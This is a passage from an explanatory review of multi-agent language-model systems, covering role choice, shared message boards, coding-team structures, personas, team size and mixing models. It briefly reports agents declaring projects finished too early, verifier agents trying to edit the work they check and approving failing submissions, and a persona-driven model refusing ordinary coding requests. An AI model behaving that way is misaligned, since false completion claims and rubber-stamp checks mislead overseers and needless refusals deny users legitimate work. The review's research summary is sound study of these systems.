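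A direct comparison of free and fixed roles in teams of eight agents gives little support to that advice. Free roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594, a gain of 3.5 per cent, or about a third of a point out of 16. They lowered the score of GLM-5, an open model, from 0.574 to 0.519, or 9.6 per cent. But GLM-5 still scored 12.2 per cent higher under Sequential than under Coordinator. If choosing roles hurt GLM-5, the gain from Sequential probably came from agents reading the earlier work. Dochkina doesn't report a Sequential team with assigned roles, which would settle the question.

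Dochkina infers from just two models that only models above some level of ability benefit from organising themselves. The explanation is inconsistent. Claude's agents chose to sit out 8.6 per cent of the time and GLM-5's only 0.8 per cent, which Dochkina cites as a sign that weaker models judge their own competence poorly. But elsewhere Dochkina faults weaker models for sitting out too often.

The judge's scores may reflect something other than the quality of the work. In another part of the experiment, which used fixed structures, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer longer answers. The experiment also has no single-agent baseline, and Sequential is slow because 16 agents work one after another.

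Copies of one model make similar choices, which helps explain why agents that choose simultaneously do badly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that started together each named their separate branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". Agents that choose roles at the same time are likely to pick the same ones too. Under Sequential, a later agent can see that a role is taken.

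Self-organising teams also have trouble deferring to their best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that such teams underperformed by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent, even when the researchers told them which agent was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, more so in larger teams. Compromising also made the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead, so giving the expert the final word would remove some of that protection.

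### Speaking without being asked

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, November 2026) measured which of 13 models share information without being told to. In each run, five copies of one model tried to predict the outputs of the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could look up only eight values per function, and its score depended only on its own predictions. The prompt announced a shared message board in one sentence but didn't mention other agents, and the agents didn't know that they all had the same functions.

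A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and always guessing zero gives a score of about 0.5. The table gives results for eight of the models, averaged over ten runs each.

| Model | Score without the board | Messages per run | Change in score with the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.315 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
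| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.023 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.015 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0.0 | +0.001 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.000 |

Models that scored higher without the board generally posted to it more, but only three models gained much from it. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, never posted. Argon gained the most, reaching 0.943, although GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Argon without the board and posted about as much or more.

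The gain came from pooling observations. Five agents with eight values each together hold up to 40 values for a function, so a message can give an agent information it could not have worked out alone. When each agent could look up 32 values by itself, the gains for Sol and Astra largely disappeared. Sol's agents also made 31.8 posts per run after reading another agent's message when they shared all their functions, compared with 7.7 when they shared none.

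Posting helped only if other agents read the posts in time. Claude Fable's agents mostly solved the problem alone and then posted a summary. With budgets of 16 or 32 values and identical functions, no other agent read any of these summaries. Argon's and Astra's agents also differed in timing in the runs that Eichhorn and colleagues examined closely. Astra's agents first shared results after using seven of their eight lookups. Argon's agents asked each other to "please HOLD your queries", then divided the remaining lookups so that each one tested something different.

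A builder therefore can't assume that agents will use a channel well just because it exists. Every run let the agents decide whether to share, so the results don't show whether an instruction to share would have helped the silent models. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting, and Eichhorn and colleagues did not test how one agent would do with all 40 lookups.

### When coding agents pick their own tasks

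Deciding who should assign tasks is harder in software projects, because agents change the same files. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) borrows two predictions from the study of computer networks. If one agent hands out fixed tasks, the whole team may have to wait for its slowest member. If agents pick tasks as they go, nobody has to wait for a fixed assignment, but they send more messages and overwrite each other's work. In tests with up to five agents and 20 coding subtasks, teams that picked their own subtasks did have these conflicts and send more messages.

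Engineers at Cursor, which makes a code editor, had the same problems with larger teams. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes their first design, in which agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three. Removing the locks didn't solve a second problem. With no agent responsible for the whole project, agents avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes.

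A very similar arrangement worked at Anthropic. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini let 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 choose their own tasks, with no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file named after it, and the version-control software rejected a second claim to the same task. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, the agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The compiler could build the Linux operating system and passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites.

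The two accounts differ in the models, the projects and the locks, so no single cause explains the different outcomes. Carlini's agents had a separate lock file for each task, so they didn't need to queue for a shared one. They also had hundreds of failing tests, so each agent could work on a different one. This stopped working when the agents had to build the Linux kernel, which was one large task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random, so that each agent faced different bugs in the remaining ones. The agents still chose their work, but Carlini had first split the job into separate pieces.

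The search for security flaws already divides into separate parts, and the choice between assigning tasks and letting agents choose their own matters less there. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and let them search 15 open-source projects as they liked. These agents found 266 flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, using 27 million tokens. Agents working alone in assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws found by the agents with a forum lay outside the assigned areas. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when it counts only the core code. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so a builder may gain most from running both methods for this kind of search.

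### Dividing authority in large coding teams

Cursor abandoned equal status and tried several ways of dividing authority, which Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, described in February 2026:

- **A fixed plan:** a planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out the tasks, workers did them and a judge decided whether to continue. The team moved at the pace of its slowest worker and couldn't adjust the plan midway.
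- **One lead agent:** the executor also took over the planning. With so many duties, it stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished too early.
- **A tree of planners:** a root planner owned the whole project and wrote no code. It could pass part of its scope to subplanners. Each worker did one task on its own copy of the code, spoke to no other worker, and sent a written report to the planner that had requested the task.

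The tree spent a week building a web browser, with hundreds of agents and a peak of about 1,000 code changes an hour. It had no central agent to check and merge the work, because one had created a bottleneck in an earlier version. Lin thought workers could resolve their own conflicts.

By July, Cursor had changed its mind about that. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes workers as bad at resolving conflicts, because they overwrite the other agent's change or give up their own. A neutral agent now merges the two changes. Planners must make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question, since planners unaware of each other had built the same component twice. Workers gained one freedom, to change core code outside their task if they leave a comment explaining why. Without that permission, they left the code alone even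 when it needed changing.

Cursor compared the old and new teams on rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual alone. Both used the same models and had four hours. The new teams passed between 73 and 85 per cent of a hidden test suite, and the old ones between 11 and 77 per cent. With the model Grok 4.5, the old team had more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it in its second hour, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The old team made changes about 70 times as fast, but much of that activity undid or repeated other agents' work.

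The new team also had new version-control software, several kinds of reviewer and a guide that the agents wrote for each other. The comparison shows that the changes as a whole helped, but not how much of the gain came from who could decide what. It also doesn't show whether the team was better than one strong agent, because Cursor graded its single-agent runs only informally.

Anthropic varied authority alone in teams of 10 to 80 agents that had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. One prompt told agents to form their own teams, another prescribed the kinds of team, and a third made one agent the chief executive. The prompts made little difference, but all the games were so bad that the benefits of a better structure may have been impossible to detect. Behavior differed much more between models. In teams of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them.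 Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged often and also did real work on shared files, so newer models may be able to handle the freedom that caused chaos among older ones.

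## Do personas make agents perform better?

A persona rarely makes an agent's answers more accurate, and with small models it often makes them worse. It can change the style, length and character of what an agent writes, which is sometimes useful. Other parts of an agent's instructions, such as its task and the files it may open, can matter more, but many studies don't separate these from the persona.

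### What a role text can do

The text that gives an agent its role can serve three functions, shown here for the merger team.

| Function | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a character | "You are a cautious auditor" | How the agent writes and reasons |
| Assigns a subtask | "Compare every figure in the report with the filings" | Which work the agent does |
| Restricts tools or information | The agent may read the report but not edit it | What the agent can know and do |

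A persona in the narrow sense is only the description of a character. MetaGPT's product manager has a name and a job title, but it also has to write a requirements document and receives only the messages its role needs. When a team of such agents does well, the result can't show whether the job titles contributed.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that use personas to improve performance. Some, including the MetaGPT paper, did not compare the same system with and without personas, and 15 tested only OpenAI's models.

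Working products often keep the persona short. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the standing instructions of eleven coding agents. The instructions for Mini-SWE-agent begin "You are a helpful assistant that can interact with a computer", and those for Aider tell the model to act as an expert software developer. Other instructions set rules of behaviour, such as Mistral Vibe's list of banned filler words.

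### Personas for a single agent

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also ran their own test on nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks covered factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They compared each model without a persona to the same model told to act as an expert in the subject, a person with a certain level of education, or a person with an irrelevant detail such as a name or favourite colour.

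Expert personas improved performance or did not change it significantly on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. With moderately specialised experts, Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37 per cent of tasks and got significantly worse on none. With the most specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22 per cent of tasks and improved on half as many.

Models did slightly better with more specialised expert personas. For some personas, another model read each question and wrote an expert to match, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation. Each step towards a narrower field added 0.8 points of accuracy on average. The persona itself may not cause that gain, because an expert written to fit the question also gives the model a hint about the topic.

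Irrelevant details hurt performance more. A name or favourite colour significantly changed performance on 14 to 59 per cent of tasks, depending on the model, and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. These figures use the worst result from twelve names or six colours on each task, which will often be low by chance. However, a regression that compared types of persona also found significant drops for names and colours. Larger models were no more robust to these details. Telling models to ignore them helped only those with at least 70 billion parameters.

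Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. A model learns facts and reasoning in pretraining, when it learns to predict text, and learns tone, format and when to refuse requests in a later stage, instruction tuning. They argue that a persona strengthens the habits from instruction tuning but interferes with recalling what the model learned in pretraining.

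The persona tests used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how scores changed when three small models received a persona chosen to match the question's category.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
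| Role-play | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 |
| Extracting information | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 |
| Science | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 |
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Mathematics | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 |
| MMLU, per cent correct | 71.7 → 69.0 | 68.4 → 46.3 | 59.8 → 58.4 |

Personas helped Qwen and Llama where format and tone matter and hurt them in mathematics, coding and factual recall, which roughly fits the explanation. In one example of such a loss, Mistral was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes totals less than 3, so the answer is 35/36, but with a mathematician persona it counted nine such outcomes.

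The evidence that personas improve performance is weaker. Mistral did worse with a persona in all eight categories, including role-play and writing. Each category has only ten questions, so changes of a few tenths mean little. The paper's text reports a gain of 0.65 on extraction, but its main table shows that the extraction expert raised Qwen's score by only 0.20. That is less than Qwen's average gain of 0.55 across all twelve personas, most of them unrelated to the task.

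The loss of factual accuracy is better supported, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions. Even a persona of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", lowered accuracy from 71.6 to 68.0 per cent, and a description of about 150 tokens lowered it to 66.3. Llama's fall of 22 points needs more caution, because it scored only 21.8 per cent on social science, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The persona may have biased its choice of letter. The "expert" persona for that subject also only described a helpful assistant.

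A persona was more useful for refusing harmful requests. On the JailbreakBench test, a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of attacks that a model refused from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent.

### Stronger models

Personas have less room to raise accuracy in newer models. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) tested two strong models on writing code under three personas. Without a persona, Claude Opus was correct 92 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 97 per cent, and no persona raised either figure. Under a persona named Linnea, Opus fell to 67 per cent, mainly because it wrote disclaimers in character or refused to produce code. GPT-5.5 fell only to 95 per cent under the same persona.

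Another persona, Ron, shortened the output by about 30 per cent for Opus and 25 per cent for GPT-5.5. Correctness fell by about three points for Opus and one point for GPT-5.5. A persona can therefore control length, though a direct instruction to be brief might do the same.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on more than 1,000 questions from the Law School Admission Test with no added instructions, with an expert persona or with a fixed answer format. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between about 98 and 99 per cent in every case. The expert persona did not hurt their scores, but the scores were so close to the maximum that there was little room for it to improve them.

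*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) tested personas that stated only an agent's race, gender, religion or profession, which were irrelevant to its tasks. GPT-4o-mini's performance fell by up to 19 per cent under racial personas, and DeepSeek V3's changed by similar amounts. Tasks that needed planning over several steps were the most vulnerable. The safest default for builders is to leave out biographical details that don't bear on the work.

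### Different personas in a debating team

Personas might help a team even if they don't help one agent, since agents that think differently should make different mistakes. *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, which compared debate with voting on 23 small open models, also tested this idea. Three copies of a model debated, each with a different persona chosen from a set of 50, and the control was the same debate without personas.

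To measure how much a trio's personas differ, the experiment fed each persona to the model and recorded the list of numbers that the model's last layer produced. It then calculated the similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical personas and 0 for unrelated ones. If the three similarities are a, b and c, the diversity score is the determinant of the table of similarities:

D = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

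D is 0 when the personas are identical and rises to 1 when they have nothing in common. These invented trios show how D varies.

| Trio | a, b, c | D |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical personas | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Two near-copies and one unrelated persona | 0.95, 0, 0 | 0.10 |
| Three moderately similar personas | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Three unrelated personas | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The trio with two near-copies has a lower average similarity than the moderately similar trio (0.32 against 0.5), but its score is much lower. The determinant is therefore low when two agents are almost the same, even if the third is very different.

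Fifty personas form 19,600 possible trios. For each model, the experiment used eleven trios from a ranking of all of them by D, including the most similar and the most different. The table shows the change in accuracy for those two trios, in percentage points, compared with debate without personas.

| Task | Most similar trio | Most different trio |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −4.3 | −2.7 |
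| MMLU (exam questions) | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Biographies (share of checkable claims that are true) | −7.1 | −3.8 |

Near-identical personas lowered performance by 4 to 7 points. Trios with the most different personas recovered only part of that loss, so they still did worse than agents with no personas. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* calls the loss a persona tax and suggests that playing any part uses capacity that a small model needs for the task. Stronger models in the pool lost less, which fits this explanation.

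However, the average loss varied by 21 points between personas, and the length of the description explained under 9 per cent of that variation. The content of a persona evidently matters a good deal, so a uniform penalty can't be the whole explanation. The effect also differed greatly between models. On arithmetic, personas lowered Ministral-3-8B's debate accuracy from 96 to 54 per cent but raised Phi-4's from 66 to 93.

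The ladder tests the theory of diverse agents less directly than it seems, because more diverse personas did not make agents disagree more often in their opening answers, and so apparently did little to make their errors more independent. Giving one model different personas is a weak way to create different opinions.

The personas were also deliberately extreme. They included a Zen master who communicates in riddles, a pirate captain and an infant who cannot yet speak, and few were relevant to the questions. A team of a careful mathematician and a sceptical checker might do better. Personas may also help larger models. On MMLU, the persona team using the largest model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 87 per cent, against 84 for plain debate and 83 for a vote over nine answers. But one model with 100 questions per task is too little evidence to establish that larger models benefit.

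Giving agents more relevant roles has not clearly improved their performance. *ExRole* (2026) finds that changing role labels doesn't reliably improve how well teams answer multi-hop questions through search. The paper instead derives roles from records of how agents behaved, then trains the model to act on them. In Dochkina's experiment, letting agents choose their own roles helped one model slightly and hurt another, which also gives little reason to expect much from labels.

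*Agents with Feelings?* (2026) is more favourable to personas. It varied the personality and emotion of agents in software teams and kept the task, workflow and role instructions fixed. The best team with mixed profiles beat the best team with one shared profile in six of eight combinations of model and task. There are many more ways to mix profiles than to share one, so mixed teams may have had more chances to produce a high score by luck. Some profiles also made agents work harder without consistently improving the result.

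### Personas and new ideas

Accuracy is the wrong test for brainstorming, where a team may want unusual answers. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked teams of agents for solutions to six problems, including plastic waste and staff turnover. Five people rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing where they came from, and the creativity score was the product of the two ratings. In the teams of GPT-4.1 agents, the agents had no personas, shared one persona or each had a different one.

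| Personas | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.269 |
| Different | 0.480 | 0.585 | 0.267 |
| All the same | 0.461 | 0.587 | 0.258 |

Personas made the ideas more useful but less novel, and these effects cancelled out, so creativity did not differ significantly. A persona could still help someone who wants practical suggestions, but the different viewpoints did not make the ideas more original.

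Instructions about the steps of the work helped GPT-4.1 much more. Teams that rated each other's ideas without discussing them scored 0.212. The score rose to 0.308 when agents repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones. A procedure with one phase for novelty and another for usefulness scored 0.084 higher than no discussion. The number of tokens did not explain these gains. OpenAI's o3 model at a high reasoning setting scored between 0.322 and 0.345 under every procedure, so models that already reason at length may need such instructions less.

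### Assigned subtasks and enforced limits

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of what the other two functions of a role text contribute. It used teams of three agents for programming and data tasks. A planner read the full requirements, an executor changed the files after reading only a short brief, and a verifier checked the outcome against the requirements. In one version, the prompts alone defined these roles, and all three agents shared the same tools and messages. In another, the operating system blocked each agent from files and tools outside its role.

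The two versions solved about equally many tasks, but with prompts alone, the verifier tried to edit the executor's code 256 times, compared with 72 times under enforced limits. Telling an agent that it is the verifier didn't stop it from trying to change the work it was checking. This matters to a builder who wants an independent check, even if the success rate stays the same.

*TeamBench* also measured how much each subtask contributed, using Gemini 3 Flash on 155 tasks with enforced limits. The planner added 2.4 points to the average score, mostly on hard tasks whose requirements contained rules the executor couldn't have guessed. The verifier lowered the score by 5.5 points. In a related experiment with models from three companies, verifiers approved 49 per cent of the submissions that failed the automatic tests.

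The planner helped partly because the experiment hid the requirements from the executor, which would not have needed a planner if it could have read them itself. A single agent with access to everything scored only 0.5 points below the full team, a difference that could be due to chance. The team led by 15.7 points on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, and trailed by 7 to 10 points on the three-fifths where the single agent scored highest. As with the 45 per cent rule, sorting tasks by the single agent's own measured score exaggerates this pattern.

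## How many agents should there be, and should they run on different models?

On a fixed budget, adding agents seems to stop helping somewhere below ten, because each new agent adds turns and leaves less reasoning for each one. Much larger teams make sense mainly when there is more work to divide. Mixing models can cut costs sharply, since routine jobs don't need the strongest model, but it hasn't made debating teams more accurate than a vote among the same models.

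### How turns grow with team size

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for T, the total number of turns that n agents take on a task. A turn is one step of reasoning and response.

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For three agents, 3.5 to the power 1.724 is about 8.7, which gives roughly 24 turns. The exponent would be close to 1 if each agent took the same number of turns regardless of team size, and close to 2 if total turns grew with the number of pairs of agents. The fitted value is between the two, and going from three agents to six almost triples the total turns.

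The table divides up the experiment's average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, which did not increase with team size. The first row uses the measured number of turns for a single agent, and the other rows use the number given by the formula.

| Agents | Turns in total | Turns per agent | Tokens per agent | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 4,800 | 670 |
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 1,600 | 200 |
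| 6 | 69 | 11 | 800 | 70 |
| 10 | 157 | 16 | 480 | 30 |

An agent in a team of ten would have only thirty tokens, or about one sentence, to take in the other agents' messages, decide what they mean for its own part and reply. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each one has too few tokens to reason with.

The rows for six and ten agents are extrapolations, because the main experiment used only three working agents. The formula also ignores team structure, which made a large difference at the same team size. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns, while three debating agents took 26.1. Independent agents have no messages to answer, so if each kept taking the same number of turns, ten of them would need about 38 turns instead of the 157 the formula predicts. The formula is therefore a reason for caution about teams that exchange many messages, especially when the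 builder can't raise the budget.

### Tests with up to nine agents

Kim and colleagues also ran teams of one, three, five, seven and nine agents on two models. With the weaker one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance rose up to seven agents and then fell. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralised team peaked earlier, and the centralised team gained little beyond five agents.

These results are consistent with the idea behind the 45 per cent rule, that a strong model has less to gain from a team, but not with a hard limit of three or four agents. Two models from one company are too few to establish the best team size for other systems, though they give some reason to test a larger team when the model is weak.

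The regression behind the 45 per cent rule gives weak evidence for adding agents. Overlap, meaning that several agents do the same subtask, is associated with slightly better results as the number of agents grows (coefficient 0.024, p = 0.034). Kim and colleagues estimate a gain of about five points for four agents by computing 0.024 × 0.50 × 4. That calculation applies a coefficient for standardised inputs to raw values, which they warn against elsewhere. The effect is also no longer statistically significant once they correct for having tested 19 effects, so it is a poor reason to add agents.

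### From 8 to 256 agents without a loss

Dochkina studied self-organising teams on invented business problems and reports that quality held steady up to 256 agents. The result comes from two experiments with GPT-4.1-mini, one in which agents had fixed roles and one in which they chose their own. A language model rated quality, with a maximum score of 1.

| Agents | Fixed roles: score | Fixed roles: tokens | Own roles: score | Own roles: minutes |
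|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.954 | 3,164 | – | – |
| 16 | 0.952 | 3,200 | – | – |
| 32 | 0.955 | 3,270 | – | – |
| 64 | 0.949 | 3,537 | 0.964 | 10.9 |
| 128 | – | – | 0.958 | 11.5 |
| 256 | – | – | 0.967 | 13.0 |

A statistical test found no significant difference between 64 and 256 agents (p = 0.61). The paper's abstract cites this result for scaling up to 256 agents in general, but the test covers only the range from 64 upwards. The evidence within that range is fairly good, with 6,000 runs and a largest gap between scores of 0.009, or about a seventh of a point out of 16.

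Differences between the two experiments explain most of the apparent conflict between this finding and the turn formula. The runs with 64 to 256 agents used only the easiest tasks, such as reviewing the security of one software interface, which involve a single field and three to five independent steps. Scores were about 0.96, or 15.4 points out of 16, which left almost nothing for extra agents to improve. There was no single-agent baseline, so one agent might have done just as well.

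The agents also had no fixed budget to divide, and they could stay out of a task. In the team of 256, about 45 per cent did so, leaving roughly 140 active. The token counts suggest that many agents with fixed roles also did very little. If 3,537 tokens is the total for a team of 64, each agent accounts for about 55, which is hardly enough to read the task. Dochkina's result is useful to a builder who doesn't know the right team size, because it suggests that surplus agents do little harm if they are free to do nothing, but it gives no reason to choose a team of 256.

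### When the work grows with the team

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) studied teams of 8 to 512 agents in seven structures, over about 98,000 runs. The tasks came from four benchmarks and covered question answering, reasoning, coding and planning. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, with a context window of only 4,000 tokens. They logged each time an agent delegated a subtask, revised or contradicted a claim, or merged several claims into one.

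Work became less evenly spread as teams grew. The Gini coefficient in the table measures this inequality and is 0 when all agents contribute equally.

| Agents | Share of the work done by the busiest tenth | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 |
| 512 | 29% | 0.39 |

Venkatesh and Cui attribute this to how agents choose what to work on. Claims that already have replies attract more, so the agents that made them early stay at the centre of the discussion. Venkatesh and Cui call these agents an intellectual elite, though every agent ran on the same model and the elite became central because of timing.

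Unfinished work is a bigger problem than unequal work. As agents join, new subtasks and objections multiply, but the merging of results doesn't keep up. The number of merges per step that opened something new fell from 0.21 in small teams with short discussions to 0.07 in the largest discussions among 512 agents. If a team of that size were analysing a company merger, agents would raise hundreds of questions about regulators and suppliers, and few would combine the answers. Of the most active runs, 68 per cent failed, and these had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones.

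To test whether the lack of merging caused the failures, Venkatesh and Cui made agents stop and combine their results whenever merging fell too far behind. Success rose by between 2 and 12 per cent in relative terms, so a 12 per cent gain on a success rate of 48 per cent is about six points. The gain was smallest for question answering in a chain and largest for planning in densely connected teams, where merging had lagged most. This is better evidence than the correlation because they changed the merging and kept the model the same.

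Structure made a similar difference. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in four of the structures, with four different models.

| Structure | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 43 | 40 | 36 | 19 |
| Star (one hub) | 47 | 44 | 42 | 26 |
| Fully connected | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Hierarchy | 53 | 49 | 46 | 31 |

The hierarchy scored highest and the chain lowest with every model. The gap between them was 9 to 12 points, about half the gap between the strongest and weakest models.

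These results don't establish how many agents a given task needs. By the paper's formula, the workload grew from 5 tasks for 8 agents to 105 tasks for 512, so a larger team always had a larger job. The success rates in the table also average over team sizes, and the study has no single-agent baseline. It does measure what goes wrong inside a large team. The short context windows probably made those problems worse, because an agent with 4,000 tokens can't read many reports before merging them.

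### Why extra copies of one model stop helping

Correlated errors also limit how much a larger team helps, even if the agents exchange no messages. By the formula in *PACE*, any number of answers whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent answers. With a correlation of 0.25, the limit is four. Nine such answers are equivalent to three independent ones, and a hundred to only 3.9.

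Lowering the correlation raises that limit, and the obvious way to lower it is to use different models, since companies train them on different data in different ways. If mixing models brought the correlation down to 0.1, nine answers would count as much as five independent ones, and the limit would rise to ten. But the formula assumes all members are equally accurate, and a weaker model may make different mistakes only because it makes more of them.

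### Strong and weak models in one team

Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark. Most combined a strong and a weak model from the same company: GPT-5 with GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 3.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 2.0 Flash. The table shows the percentage of questions that centralised teams answered correctly.

| Company | Strong model throughout | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
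|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 34 | 19 | 21 |
| Anthropic | 43 | 37 | 42 |
| Google | 37 | 18 | 23 |

Mixing models lowered accuracy in all of these teams. A seventh team, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5 workers, answered only 17 per cent of questions correctly, about half as many as a team built wholly from either model. With that team included, mixing lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on average. Two strong models can evidently work together badly, but we can't tell from a single configuration whether the cause is how they read each other's messages.

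The Anthropic row is uncertain because the paper gives the baseline for a team of only Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 43 per cent in one place and 32 per cent in another. With the lower figure, both mixed Claude teams beat the Sonnet-only team, and the average loss across the seven teams shrinks from 12.6 points to about 9. Mixed teams still do worse on average, but whether Claude models benefit from mixing depends on which baseline is right.

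Strong workers with a weak orchestrator scored 2 to 5 points higher than the reverse with models from all three companies. Kim and colleagues infer that the workers' ability matters more. However, each configuration answered only about 100 questions, so gaps of this size could be chance. Żywot and colleagues found almost the opposite with small Qwen models. Thinking by the orchestrator raised the score, while the size of the subagents hardly mattered. Which role matters more probably depends on which part of the task is hard. On a web research task, the workers have to find the facts, and a good plan can't make up for a page that a worker misread.

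Decentralised teams coped better with weak members.

| Company | Three strong | Two strong, one weak | One strong, two weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 | 56 | 51 |
| Anthropic | 43 | 45 | 48 |
| Google | 43 | 47 | 37 |

Mixing raised the score by two points on average, which is well within the noise. (The Anthropic baseline is again in doubt, since the paper gives it as 37 elsewhere.) But replacing one strong agent in three with a cheap one did not lower the score for any company, so it could save money for a builder who pays by the token. This may be because the strong agents in a debate see the weak one's mistakes and can outvote it, whereas under an orchestrator no other agent does the weak worker's part of the job.

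### Mixed debates against mixed votes

A fair test of mixed models has to separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the conversation between them. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* did this with 80 teams, each made of three different small open models. It sorted the models into strong, middling and weak, and formed teams from every combination of the three levels. No team had two models of the same generation from one company. The control was again a vote over nine separate answers, here three from each member.

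The debates scored 88.4 per cent on average and the votes 89.4. The difference of 1.04 points has a confidence interval from 0.52 to 1.61, and a second run with different questions gave a difference of 0.93. Debate scored higher in only 83 of the 320 comparisons, each of one team on one task, and many of the others were ties. The gap is small, but debate costs more to run, so it would have to score higher than voting to be worthwhile.

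Other mixtures of models gave similar results. When a team had only two different models, with the stronger one appearing twice, debate scored 2.7 points lower than voting. With five agents built from four models, debate and voting tied. Debate clearly beat voting only on MMLU exam questions, when the weakest of four models appeared twice. It led there by 2.8 points, but one win among so many comparisons could easily be luck.

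Mixed teams corrected themselves more often, overturning 63.7 per cent of wrong opening majorities, against 42.9 per cent for teams of identical copies. Voting without discussion gained as much from mixing models. In 19 cases, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member's single answer by at least ten points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points, while votes by the same models gained 16.4 points. Part of the gain comes from comparing nine answers with one, since nine answers from the best member alone would also have beaten its single answer.

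Accuracy depended mostly on which models were in the team. All-strong teams scored 93.7 per cent, all-middling teams 87.0 and all-weak teams 75.6, and mixed teams fell in between, in the order expected from their members' strength. Adding a weaker model for variety therefore tends to lower accuracy more than the variety raises it. The evidence covers only small models and questions with short answers.

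### A model for each seat

The strongest argument for mixing models is that it can save money, because some agents have easier jobs and don't need the best model. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (Cai, Xian and colleagues, 2026) presents UniMASO, a system that chooses a model for each agent while also rewriting the agents' prompts. It could choose among three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and two DeepSeek-V4 models, the cheaper Flash and the stronger Pro.

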